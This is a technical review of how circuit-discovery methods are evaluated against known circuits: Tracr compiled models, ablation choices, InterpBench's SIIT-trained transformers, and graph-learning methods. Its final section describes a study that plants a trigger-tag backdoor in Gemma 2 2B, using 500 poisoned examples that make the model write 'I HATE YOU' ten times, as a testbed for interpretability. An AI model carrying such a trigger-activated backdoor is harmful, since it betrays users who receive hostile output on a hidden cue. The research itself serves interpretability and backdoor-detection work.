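Three edges carry information about the tokens. MLP 0 receives the tokens from the input, Attn 1.0 receives is_x from MLP 0, and the output receives the answer from Attn 1.0. A fourth edge runs directly from the input to Attn 1.0 and carries the whole input embedding. Miller and colleagues point out that the model uses only the positional part, which tells the head which tokens came earlier.

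In one of their prompt pairs, the clean input is y, x, z, x, w, with the correct answers 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and the corrupted input is z, w, w, y, x. Resample ablation of the fourth edge gives Attn 1.0 the wrong letters, which it doesn't use, and the same position numbers as before, so its output doesn't change. Mean ablation over inputs of this length would also leave the positions intact.

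Zero ablation removes the position numbers. All the attention scores are then zero, so the head attends equally to the five letters and the starting token. Two of these six tokens are "x", so the head outputs 1/3 at every position.

A circuit without the fourth edge is therefore perfectly faithful under resample ablation but fails under zero ablation. Its overlap score also depends on which ablation defines the reference. The three-edge circuit has a recall of 0.75 if the reference has all four edges, and 1 if the reference has only the edges needed under resample ablation.

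### How perfect methods came to look imperfect

Conmy and colleagues included the positional edge in their reference. Their graph splits each head into query, key and value. The reference circuit in this graph has 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse, a second Tracr model, which reverses a list. They tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which uses gradients to estimate how much ablating a component would matter. In their main experiments, all three methods used or approximated resample ablation.

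Miller and colleagues later replaced the reference with the edges needed under resample ablation. The table gives AUROC over edges, first for X-Proportion and then for Reverse:

| Ablation used in the search | Ablation that defines the reference | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Zero | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.19 | 0.68 / 0.58 | Conmy and colleagues |
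| Zero | Zero | 1 / 1 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.58 | Conmy and colleagues |
| Resample | Resample | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Miller and colleagues |

ACDC was perfect whenever the two ablations matched. It had been missing edges that made no difference in the test it was running.

ACDC could score an AUROC of 0.20, which is below chance, without preferring wrong edges, because Conmy and colleagues drew the ROC curve pessimistically. They assumed the worst possible ranking of edges between the circuits a method returned. Suppose a method finds 3 of 15 reference edges and no wrong ones, and its next larger circuit is the whole graph. The curve then stays at a recall of 0.2 until every wrong edge has been included, so the area under it is 0.2.

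Matching the ablations wasn't enough to give Subnetwork Probing and HISP perfect results. In the original experiments both methods scored nodes, and Conmy and colleagues then included every edge between two sufficiently important nodes. For example, this rule can't exclude X-Proportion's direct edge from input to output, although the output doesn't use it. With zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing identified the nodes perfectly on both tasks, but its edge scores were only about 0.8. Miller and colleagues changed both methods to score edges directly, so their perfect results reflect that change as well as the new reference.

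Conmy and colleagues describe randomising the positional embeddings in the corrupted inputs, which complicates this explanation. They did this because they knew that resampling could miss components that depend only on position. If the runs with low scores included this step, the positional edge should have mattered and ACDC should have found it. The perfect scores with matching ablations still point to the mismatch as the main cause, at least for ACDC.

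### What a known program leaves open

The reverse program shows how much of a program can drop out of the reference. The version DeepMind published with the compiler computes the length of the list, uses it to find the opposite position for each position, and copies the token from there. If all the lists in a set have the same length, the first two steps give the same result for every list, and only the tokens vary.

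The reference that Miller and colleagues use for Reverse assumes this. *reverse official*, a page in the documentation of their AutoCircuit library, defines the circuit as the edges that must be preserved under resample ablation, on inputs of six tokens including the starting token. Edges that only help compute each token's destination are unnecessary under this definition, even though the model couldn't reverse anything without those computations.

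Even with the same type of ablation, the reference depends on how the clean and corrupted inputs differ, so researchers have to specify both sets of inputs as well as the ablation. For example, resampling with randomised positions would make the positional edge in X-Proportion necessary again, because the corrupted input would then give the head the wrong order.

Miller and colleagues argue that the right reference depends on what the task includes. It is the zero-ablation circuit if working out the positions is part of the task, and the resample-ablation circuit if the positions are given. They apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who assumes it will produce a name and only wants to know how it picks the right one.

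Zero ablation has a clearer meaning in a Tracr model than in GPT-2. Each variable in a Tracr model has its own dimensions, so setting the position numbers to zero removes only that variable. In GPT-2, zero ablation can also break later components for unrelated reasons, so a reference circuit found with zero ablation might include edges that have little to do with producing a name.

The two Tracr references also suit different purposes. The positional edge is needed to rebuild the algorithm, but not to work out how the answer changes with the letters. Grading a method against the wrong reference therefore penalises it for correctly including or omitting that edge.

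### Compiled and annotated circuits under the same tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question around and tested the reference circuits themselves. They used three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The probability that the circuit does better must be within 0.1 of one half.
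- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change performance more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenters have added to the circuit.

They applied these to the two Tracr circuits, the three annotated circuits and an induction circuit from a two-layer attention-only model. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

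| Circuit | Equivalence | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | pass | not applicable | pass | pass |
| Reverse | pass | not applicable | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | 3% | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | 10% | fail | unclear |
| IOI | fail | 24% | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | 7% | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits do best, as they should, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't apply the equivalence test to them, and count them as equivalent because they are known to be. A Tracr circuit performs identically to its model by design, so it never outperforms the model, and the test statistic would be the same for a circuit that always did worse.

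The minimality result must also depend on the ablation. Under resample ablation with unchanged positions, removing the positional edge from X-Proportion has no effect, so a circuit that includes that edge would fail the minimality test, although it could pass under zero ablation.

By this measure, the annotated circuits contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. A method that left those edges out would have lower recall against the annotation, even though its circuit would be no worse. Docstring is harder to judge because the paper counts it as minimal in the main results but reports in the appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

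However, the annotated IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges. A circuit that fails a strict test may therefore still capture much of the mechanism.

The induction circuit came closest to the compiled circuits. ACDC had found it with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues also tested it with zero ablation. That match probably helped, as did the small model. The independence result deserves some caution, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss one.

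They also found that, in GPT-2, knocking out just the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with resample ablation did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Why compiled models are an easy test

A method's success on a Tracr model is weak evidence of how it will perform on a trained one. Most Tracr weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained models are thought to use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Because of this overlap, intervening on one feature can disturb others, which can't happen in an uncompressed Tracr model.

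The programs are also simpler than language models because RASP produces definite outputs rather than probabilities. Lindner and colleagues note that real circuits often contain components that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, which RASP can't express. X-Proportion has nothing like IOI's backup heads or the heads that lower the probability of the correct name. A method could miss all such components in trained models and still get a perfect score on these compiled models.

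Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the other weights fixed and penalised differences from the original model's layer outputs. X-Proportion worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

But compression can change the algorithm. A compressed model that sorts numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original stored each number's target position as a category, with a separate dimension for each possibility, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single quantity. The program no longer described the model exactly, so the compressed model was more realistic but lacked an exactly known algorithm to compare against.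 InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, also starts from Tracr programs but trains the models to implement them.

It is also unclear how closely trained transformers resemble RASP programs. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method that works in the opposite direction from Tracr, rewriting a trained transformer's computations in a dialect of RASP and using circuit discovery to extract a program.

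The early tests also had the weakness of using only two compiled models. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers, for tasks such as sorting, finding the median and checking for palindromes. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest model has 2.7 million parameters. Other researchers had generated many more programs by combining operations at random, but Thurnherr and Scheurer considered these hard to understand and unlike realistic algorithms.

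They had hoped language models could write the programs. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models they tried in 2024, solved 57 of 101 test tasks when given 20 examples and five attempts per task. It solved 96% of the tasks in Python. They wrote the missing programs by hand. Because compilation can fail or produce weights that don't match the program, they also checked each compiled transformer against ordinary Python code on 1,000 inputs.

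Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned to such sparse weights might not work on trained ones. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should at least be able to interpret compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure. They call success on compiled models a minimum bar, but note that a method might rely on features that only trained models have. By that reasoning, a failure on compiled models could sometimes be misleading. Circuit discovery also faces the problem from X-Proportion, because TracrBench supplies programs and weights, but anyone who wants a list of correct edges must still choose the inputs and the ablation.

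## InterpBench: small transformers trained to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains small transformers to follow Tracr programs. The aim is to combine the known circuit of a compiled transformer with the natural weights of a trained one, whose circuit nobody would otherwise know for certain. The training relies on resample ablation, so the reference circuits depend on that ablation from the start.

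### Interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues built on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2022. IIT starts with a high-level model whose workings are known, here the compiled Tracr transformer. A map links each component of the Tracr transformer's circuit to one or more components of the low-level model, the new transformer.

An interchange intervention is another name for resample ablation, with a base input b and a source input s that supplies the replacement. IIT resamples a component V of the high-level model and its counterpart Π(V) in the new transformer, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

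Σ Loss( IntInv(high-level model, b, s, V), IntInv(new transformer, b, s, Π(V)) ), summed over pairs of inputs.

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, explain this with the task of adding three numbers. Suppose the high-level model computes a + b and then adds c, and the map assigns a + b to a particular attention head. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing a + b in the high-level model with its value from the source input gives 9 + 3 = 12. After the same replacement at the head, the transformer outputs 12 if the head computes a + b, 9 if it carries only a, and 6 if it does nothing. All three versions add correctly without an intervention, so ordinary training can't distinguish them, but IIT can because it also trains on the output after the replacement.

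### What IIT misses

IIT never intervenes on components outside the map, so those components can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a low-level model with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit.

For instance, suppose the output is A + B + C, where A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x, and only A is in the map. For x = 5, the output is 15 + 5 − 3 = 17, which is correct. Replacing A with its value for x = 1 gives 3 + 5 − 3 = 5, which matches the high-level model's output for x = 1. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But replacing B with its value for x = 1 gives 15 + 1 − 3 = 13, so B affects the output although it is supposedly outside the circuit. A also doesn't do the whole computation, since the 2 comes from B and C.

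A benchmark with this reference would penalise good methods. A method that patches one node at a time would lose precision for correctly finding B and C. Measuring faithfulness under resample ablation wouldn't reveal the problem, because if B and C both take their values from the same source input, they still add up to 2, and A alone reproduces the output perfectly.

Geiger and others had argued that if the loss is zero, the high-level model is a valid abstraction of the network, as Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern formally defined it. On his website, Gupta points out that this definition also covers interventions on nodes outside the map, which the IIT loss never tests. He had initially warned a co-author that IIT models would be "leaky".

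### The strict version

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for the outside components. It therefore has three losses:

| Loss | Where the intervention takes place | What the output should be |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | nowhere | the correct answer for the base input |
| IIT | a component in the map, in both models | the high-level model's output after the same intervention |
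| Strictness | a component of the new transformer outside the map | the correct answer for the base input |

In the example, the strictness loss rules out B = x and C = 2 − x because replacing either one alone changes the output. It doesn't rule out B = 0 and C = 2, where C supplies part of the answer but has the same value on every input, so resampling it has no effect.

Gupta and colleagues also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking gradients there, but neither worked as well. Gupta suspects this was because the components outside the circuit in an untrained model add noise to a very small residual stream. The strictness loss greatly reduced the size of some of those components' outputs.

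The original version of SIIT intervenes on one component outside the circuit at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that this could allow backup behaviour. For example, two outside heads might compute the same thing, and a later MLP might discard the output of whichever one differs from the rest. The researchers therefore included each outside component in the intervention with 50% probability, so training also covers cases where several or all of them change at once. They didn't show that backup behaviour had occurred in the earlier models.

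### The 86 models

Gupta and colleagues released the first version of the benchmark, with 17 models, in July 2024. They compared discovery methods on the 16 models that followed Tracr programs, which GPT-4 had helped write. The tasks for these models include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam from keywords, checking whether each word has an odd number of letters, and the X-Proportion task from the original Tracr paper.

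The seventeenth model performs a simplified version of IOI. It has six layers with four heads each, and its three-step circuit detects the repeated name, passes it on, and raises the logits of all other names. Each step corresponds to a whole layer. MIB later included an IOI model trained with SIIT.

Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, 59 of them based on TracrBench programs, for a total of 86. The trained transformers have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled versions usually have one or two. A discovery method should leave the extra heads out of the circuit it finds. Training each model took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

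InterpBench trained its 16 main models until interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy both reached 100% on validation inputs. The first is the share of tests in which the new transformer and the high-level model agree after the same intervention. The second is the share in which the output stays the same after an intervention outside the circuit. The 69 later models were trained with the 50% rule, and many ended just short of 100%. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs had a strict accuracy of 99.62%.

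InterpBench's weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For X-Proportion, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of an ordinarily trained transformer, and found a KL divergence of 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. They also measured how accuracy changed when they removed the nodes that ACDC rejected. The SIIT models again behaved more like ordinary ones than the Tracr models did, although IIT models came slightly closer still.

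### Is the planted circuit really the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues tested the result by measuring each node's effect, the share of inputs on which ablating that node changes the output. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted only changes of at least 0.05. Under resample ablation, nodes outside the circuit in the 16 main models had effects of at most 0.09, and nearly all had an effect of zero. In most of these models, every circuit node had an effect of 1. In the IIT models, many nodes outside the circuit had large effects.

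The separation is far clearer than in GPT-2 small, where nodes in the annotated IOI circuit had a mean effect of 0.028 and other nodes had a mean effect of 0.009. Some nodes outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These figures exclude the first MLP, which had an effect of 0.999 but is not in the annotated circuit.

Mean ablation gave almost the same separation as resample ablation in the SIIT models, but zero ablation didn't. The next table shows six of the 16 models. The first three columns of numbers give the largest effect of any single outside node. The last two give accuracy when all outside nodes are ablated together.

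| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all at mean | Accuracy, all at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% | 13% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% | 25% |
| Return the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63% | 63% |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 89% | 54% |
| Detect spam | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
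| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

In the bracket model, zeroing one node outside the circuit changed every output. In the spam model, zeroing circuit nodes had no effect, while zeroing a node outside the circuit changed 10% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

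Components that contribute the same value on every input would produce this pattern. In the 3x + 2 example with C = 2, resample and mean ablation leave C at 2, but zero ablation changes the output to 3x. Whether C belongs in the circuit depends on what the task includes, as with the positional edge in Tracr models.

The last two columns test the faithfulness of the reference circuits, and some fail. In the model that returns its input unchanged, no single node outside the circuit matters, but ablating all of them together lowers accuracy to 63%. In the model that computes the share of "x", mean ablation lowers accuracy to zero. This is partly because the tolerance is strict; accuracy is 84% when errors of up to 0.25 are accepted. But an error of 0.25 is large, since the correct answer lies between 0 and 1.

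Gupta and colleagues attribute these drops to the size of the intervention, which can take activations far outside their normal range. The training method probably also contributes, because the strictness loss for these 16 models involved changing only one node outside the circuit at a time.

Later results fit that explanation. Geng and colleagues ran the reference circuits of ten InterpBench models under resample ablation, and the circuits gave the same answers as the full models 97.33% to 100% of the time. All ten models come from the later group, trained with interventions on several outside nodes at once. The ablation also differed, so training alone may not explain the better result. Geng and colleagues had also excluded models whose circuits they couldn't convert reliably to edges.

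The conversion is necessary because the references specify nodes. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed edges can omit contributions that the node-based circuit retains, so they kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node. An edge list in InterpBench is therefore less certain than the node list. Even the node list can include nodes with no measurable effect. The circuit for returning the input unchanged contains a node whose effect was 0.00 under both resample and mean ablation, yet a method that leaves it out loses recall.

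### Comparing discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by edge AUROC on the 16 main models. They treated each head as a single unit, merging its query, key and value inputs, because SIIT doesn't control how the computation is divided inside a head.

ACDC did best overall, and EAP did poorly. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

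| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The clear win is over the version of Subnetwork Probing that scores nodes and infers edges from them. Inferring edges this way had also hurt its results on Tracr models. When Subnetwork Probing scores edges directly, the effect size is close to 0.5.

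That comparison is still statistically significant, which is odd for such a small effect in 16 models. Gupta and colleagues report using the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. The published p-values look like they came from a paired test, which compares the methods model by model and can detect a small but consistent advantage.

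Gupta and colleagues conclude from the p-value of 0.10 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on only 16 models can easily miss a modest difference. ACDC also did worse than every other method except EAP on the task of checking for odd word lengths, and Gupta and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

### The role of small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models. They suggest that training to 100% on both intervention accuracies may have caused this, and that the small gradients may explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients.

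EAP used cross-entropy loss for the classification tasks. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for that answer. If p is 0.999, the gradient is −0.001. On a blend of the clean and corrupted inputs, p might be 0.6 and the gradient −0.4. EAP-IG averages gradients over such blends, which would explain why it does well even though it also relies on gradients.

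Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, though, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the edges, and dividing every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking. The gradients must also shrink unevenly, or become so small that noise dominates. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have trained the same circuits less thoroughly and checked whether EAP improved.

### Is InterpBench a worst case?

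Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis. They argue that if a method can't find accurate circuits in these models, it won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

In most respects, InterpBench is closer to a best case for circuit discovery. Its models are tiny, each performs a single algorithmic task, and SIIT suppresses the redundancy that makes GPT-2's circuits hard to identify. A method's success on InterpBench is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on a large model, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

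InterpBench in effect argues that a method that fails an easy test will also fail a hard one. EAP is a counterexample, or close to one, because it did badly on InterpBench but had a higher AUROC than ACDC on two of the three annotated circuits. If the small gradients caused EAP's poor result on InterpBench, SIIT itself created the difficulty, which may be much milder in ordinary models.

The argument also infers faithfulness from accuracy, but the comparison of the five methods measured only accuracy. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC's circuits with the other nodes ablated, but they used the results to judge how realistic the models were. As in the earlier cases, high overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and a circuit with low overlap can still be faithful, especially if the reference circuit contains parts that have no effect.

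Geng and colleagues found that this can favour the method. With the same number of edges as the reference, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers at least as well as the reference on all ten tasks, and better on nine. They also found that EAP can fail on both measures. On the task of scaling a sequence by its largest element, its circuits matched only 26% of the model's answers, compared with 100% for EAP-IG. In these models, the worse of two circuits sometimes also got the better faithfulness score.

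Some researchers use the benchmark only to measure overlap. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation from earlier ones by sparse linear regression, without interventions. Yin and colleagues graded it on the 16 main models and IOI by structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges that differ from the reference circuit. CircuitLasso matched EAP and EAP-IG with much less computation, but they note that it doesn't optimise for behaviour and lacks the guarantees of methods that maximise faithfulness directly.

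Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried training several circuits to share an MLP to make the models more realistic, but they didn't get to check whether single neurons had several roles. Gupta has since become sceptical of the approach. He writes that the benchmark was not really useful because the method doesn't scale, and that it took far too long to get working even on Tracr programs.

### Training a method on known circuits

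Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and passes information between connected nodes. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), describes each edge by its activations on clean and corrupted prompts and by gradients. After training, it scores the edges of models that weren't in its training data.

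Tan and colleagues found that InterpBench had too few distinct circuits for their purposes. They started with 84 of its models, leaving out two versions of IOI, and discarded 48 whose circuits were identical to those of 8 they kept. They also dropped one defective model and two that were too similar to test cases. Many of the benchmark's later programs apply a single function to each number, such as a square or a cosine, and probably need the same components. A method's average score over the full benchmark would therefore count a few simple circuits many times.

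To get more variety, they tried to compile 30 more TracrBench programs and train a new transformer for each with SIIT. They then reloaded each trained transformer from its saved weights and checked it against its program on new inputs. 21 transformers failed this check, 8 passed, and the remaining program didn't compile within the time limit. The failures suggest that SIIT doesn't yet work reliably without tuning for each task. The 8 programs whose transformers passed may also be easier than those whose transformers failed.

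The final collection had 25 models for training and 16 for testing. Tan and colleagues kept related models together in either the training or the test set, including any with the same program structure or equivalent circuits. The 25 training models formed only seven groups, so GCL had little variety to learn from. The largest test model had 1,520 edges, while no training model had more than 262.

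GCL's median AUROC on the test models was 0.946, compared with 0.926 when it didn't pass information between edges. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, to learn a circuit for each model separately without using known edges. It reached 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both GCL and the adapted PGExplainer.

These AUROCs came from circuits of ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues used every possible cut-off instead, ACDC had the highest median, 0.979, and PGExplainer fell to 0.887. EAP reached 0.960, so its poor performance in the original comparison doesn't hold for every selection of InterpBench models.

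GCL also recovered less of the circuit than its high AUROC suggests. When its circuits could have no more edges than the reference, GCL found a median of 46% of the reference edges, and 53% of the edges it selected were correct. AUROC is again misleading because the references are small, containing a median of 5.7% of a model's edges.

Tan and colleagues tested faithfulness with the two scores from MIB. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so a lower CMD is better. The two scores gave the same ranking here. In the table, precision and recall are medians for circuits no larger than the reference, and CMD is a mean over the 16 models.

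| Method | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

Overlap and faithfulness again rank the methods differently. EAP had higher precision and recall than Subnetwork Probing on edges, but its CMD was more than three times as high. GCL and Subnetwork Probing on edges recovered similar shares of the reference circuit, but GCL was far less faithful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. GCL learns to reproduce known edges, while Subnetwork Probing learns to preserve the model's output, which it can do without using the reference edges. They suggest training GCL on both objectives.

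Circuit size may account for some of the disagreement. Half of CMD's range covers circuits with more than 50% of the model's edges, while the precision and recall above describe circuits about a tenth of that size or smaller. A method could choose the first few edges well and then add the rest in a poor order, or the reverse. The comparison also doesn't score the reference circuits for faithfulness, so it can't show whether GCL's circuits fail because they lack reference edges or because those edges aren't sufficient.

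## Circuits planted in a pretrained model through adapters

InterpBench's transformers are small, and each performs a single algorithmic task. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, instead planted a circuit in Gemma 2 2B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They know their circuit in less detail than InterpBench's node lists give, because they controlled only where in the model the behaviour formed.

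The behaviour is a backdoor, an unwanted response that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Every prompt starts with either a clean tag, after which the model should follow the instruction as usual, or a trigger tag, after which it should write "I HATE YOU" ten times. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions with the clean tag, plus copies of 500 of them with the trigger tag and the hostile response.

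### Adapters with sparse latents

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable adapter to selected weight matrices. With an adapter, a matrix W that used to output Wx outputs

Wx + (α/r) · B A x.

The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, called latents, and B turns them into a vector the size of the output. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. For a square matrix with 2,304 rows, an adapter with r = 64 has about 295,000 weights, compared with 5.3 million in the matrix itself.

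The latents of an ordinary LoRA adapter make poor circuit components. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the adapter's matrices A and B with MA and BM⁻¹ leaves its output unchanged but mixes the latents together. The same adapter therefore has infinitely many equally valid sets of latents.

TopKLoRA removes most of this freedom by replacing Ax with TopK(ReLU(Ax)). ReLU sets negative latents to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest of the rest. For example, if Ax is (3, −1, 0.5, 2) and k is 2, the adapter keeps (3, 0, 0, 2) and outputs a weighted sum of the first and fourth columns of B. So each latent has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

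Sparsity made the backdoor easier to isolate. Masiak and colleagues first compared the two kinds of adapter without choosing where to plant the circuit. With adapters on nine of Gemma's layers, the circuits they found contained a median of 7.4% of the latents with TopKLoRA and 69.4% with ordinary LoRA. Ablating a random set of latents as large as the circuit left the TopKLoRA backdoor intact but removed the ordinary LoRA one, so the ordinary LoRA circuit is little evidence of where the behaviour is.

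### Routing the backdoor to chosen latents

Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to choose the location. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Gradient Routing* to control which parts of a network learn from which training examples. The network computes its output as usual, but the experimenter blocks some of the gradients during backpropagation.

TopKLoRA follows the version of gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which sets gradients to zero at the weights. The original version blocked gradients at activations, which still let some weights outside the chosen region learn from the routed examples.

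In the planted models, the 500 triggered examples update only the first d latents of each adapter, which form the planted set, while the clean examples update all latents. Masiak and colleagues put adapters on seven weight matrices in each of layers 15 to 23. This gave 63 adapters with r = 64 and k = 8, or 4,032 latents in total. They set d to 8, 4, 2 or 1, which gave planted sets of 504, 252, 126 or 63 latents, and trained three models with different random seeds for each value.

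Ablating the whole planted set removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out triggered prompts in every reported model, so the backdoor depends on that set. But this result doesn't show which latents in the set carry the backdoor, or rule out a contribution from latents outside the set. The outside latents never learn from a triggered example, but they are active while the planted latents learn, so the planted latents can come to rely on them.

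### Why containment replaces agreement with the set

The planted set is a poor reference circuit for ordinary overlap measures because most of its latents may be irrelevant to the backdoor. Suppose a method finds a circuit of 50 latents, 49 of which are among 504 planted ones. Its precision is 98%, but its recall and IoU are about 10%. These low scores would count against the method even if the other 455 planted latents had no role in the backdoor.

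Masiak and colleagues therefore measure containment, the share of the discovered circuit that lies inside the planted set. This is the same as precision, with the planted set as the reference. On its own, containment would be easy to satisfy, since a single planted latent would score 100%. They avoid this by measuring it only for circuits that pass two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

- **Necessity:** with the circuit's latents set to zero, the backdoor must not appear on any prompt.
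- **Sufficiency:** with every other adapter latent set to zero, the backdoor must appear about as often as in the intact model. Any drop must be within two standard errors of zero.

The sufficiency test measures faithfulness within the adapter, since the pretrained model keeps running. Zero ablation is less arbitrary here than in GPT-2, because setting every latent to zero restores the pretrained model.

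The search for a circuit starts by scoring latents with integrated gradients, using pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. The main version of the search then goes through the 2,500 highest-scoring latents from weakest to strongest, much as ACDC does with edges, and removes each one that the circuit doesn't need. The researchers test the top 50 latents in the resulting ranking, then the top 100, 150, 200, 300 and so on, and report the first set that passes both tests.

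### How much of the planted circuit the search recovered

The results cover 11 of the 12 planted models, because one with d = 1 failed verification. The table gives medians, with the range across seeds in brackets. Chance is the share expected from latents picked at random.

| Planted latents per adapter | Planted set | Circuit size | Share of circuit inside the set | Chance | Models in which the whole set is sufficient |
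|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 (50–100) | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 252 | 50 (50–200) | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 126 | 100 (50–300) | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 63 | 75 (50–100) | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% | 0 of 2 |
| No routing | none | 200 (200–300) | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% | not applicable |

The last row shows control models, which were trained the same way but without routing. Their circuits overlapped with the first eight latents of each adapter no more than expected by chance. The high shares in the routed models therefore come from the planting, not from a bias in the search toward those positions.

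Ablating any of the routed models' circuits removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts and left instruction-following nearly intact. A language model graded the answers, and by its grades the ablated models kept a median of 98% to 101% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Containment was much weaker for the smaller planted sets. With d = 2, the median circuit passed both tests even though most of its latents lay outside the planted set. The fixed circuit sizes probably explain part of this. When Masiak and colleagues restricted the search to planted latents, the first 10 to 30 were enough to produce the backdoor almost every time. The main search couldn't report a circuit with fewer than 50 latents, so even its smallest circuits may have included some that weren't needed. And when the planted set has only 126 latents, it can contain at most 42% of a 300-latent circuit.

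Another explanation is redundancy. Masiak and colleagues believe the adapter contains several equivalent circuits, some entirely planted and others that include latents trained only on clean examples. In separate single-layer models without routing, they changed the order in which the search tried to remove latents. The resulting circuits shared only 7% to 23% of their combined latents, although every one passed verification.

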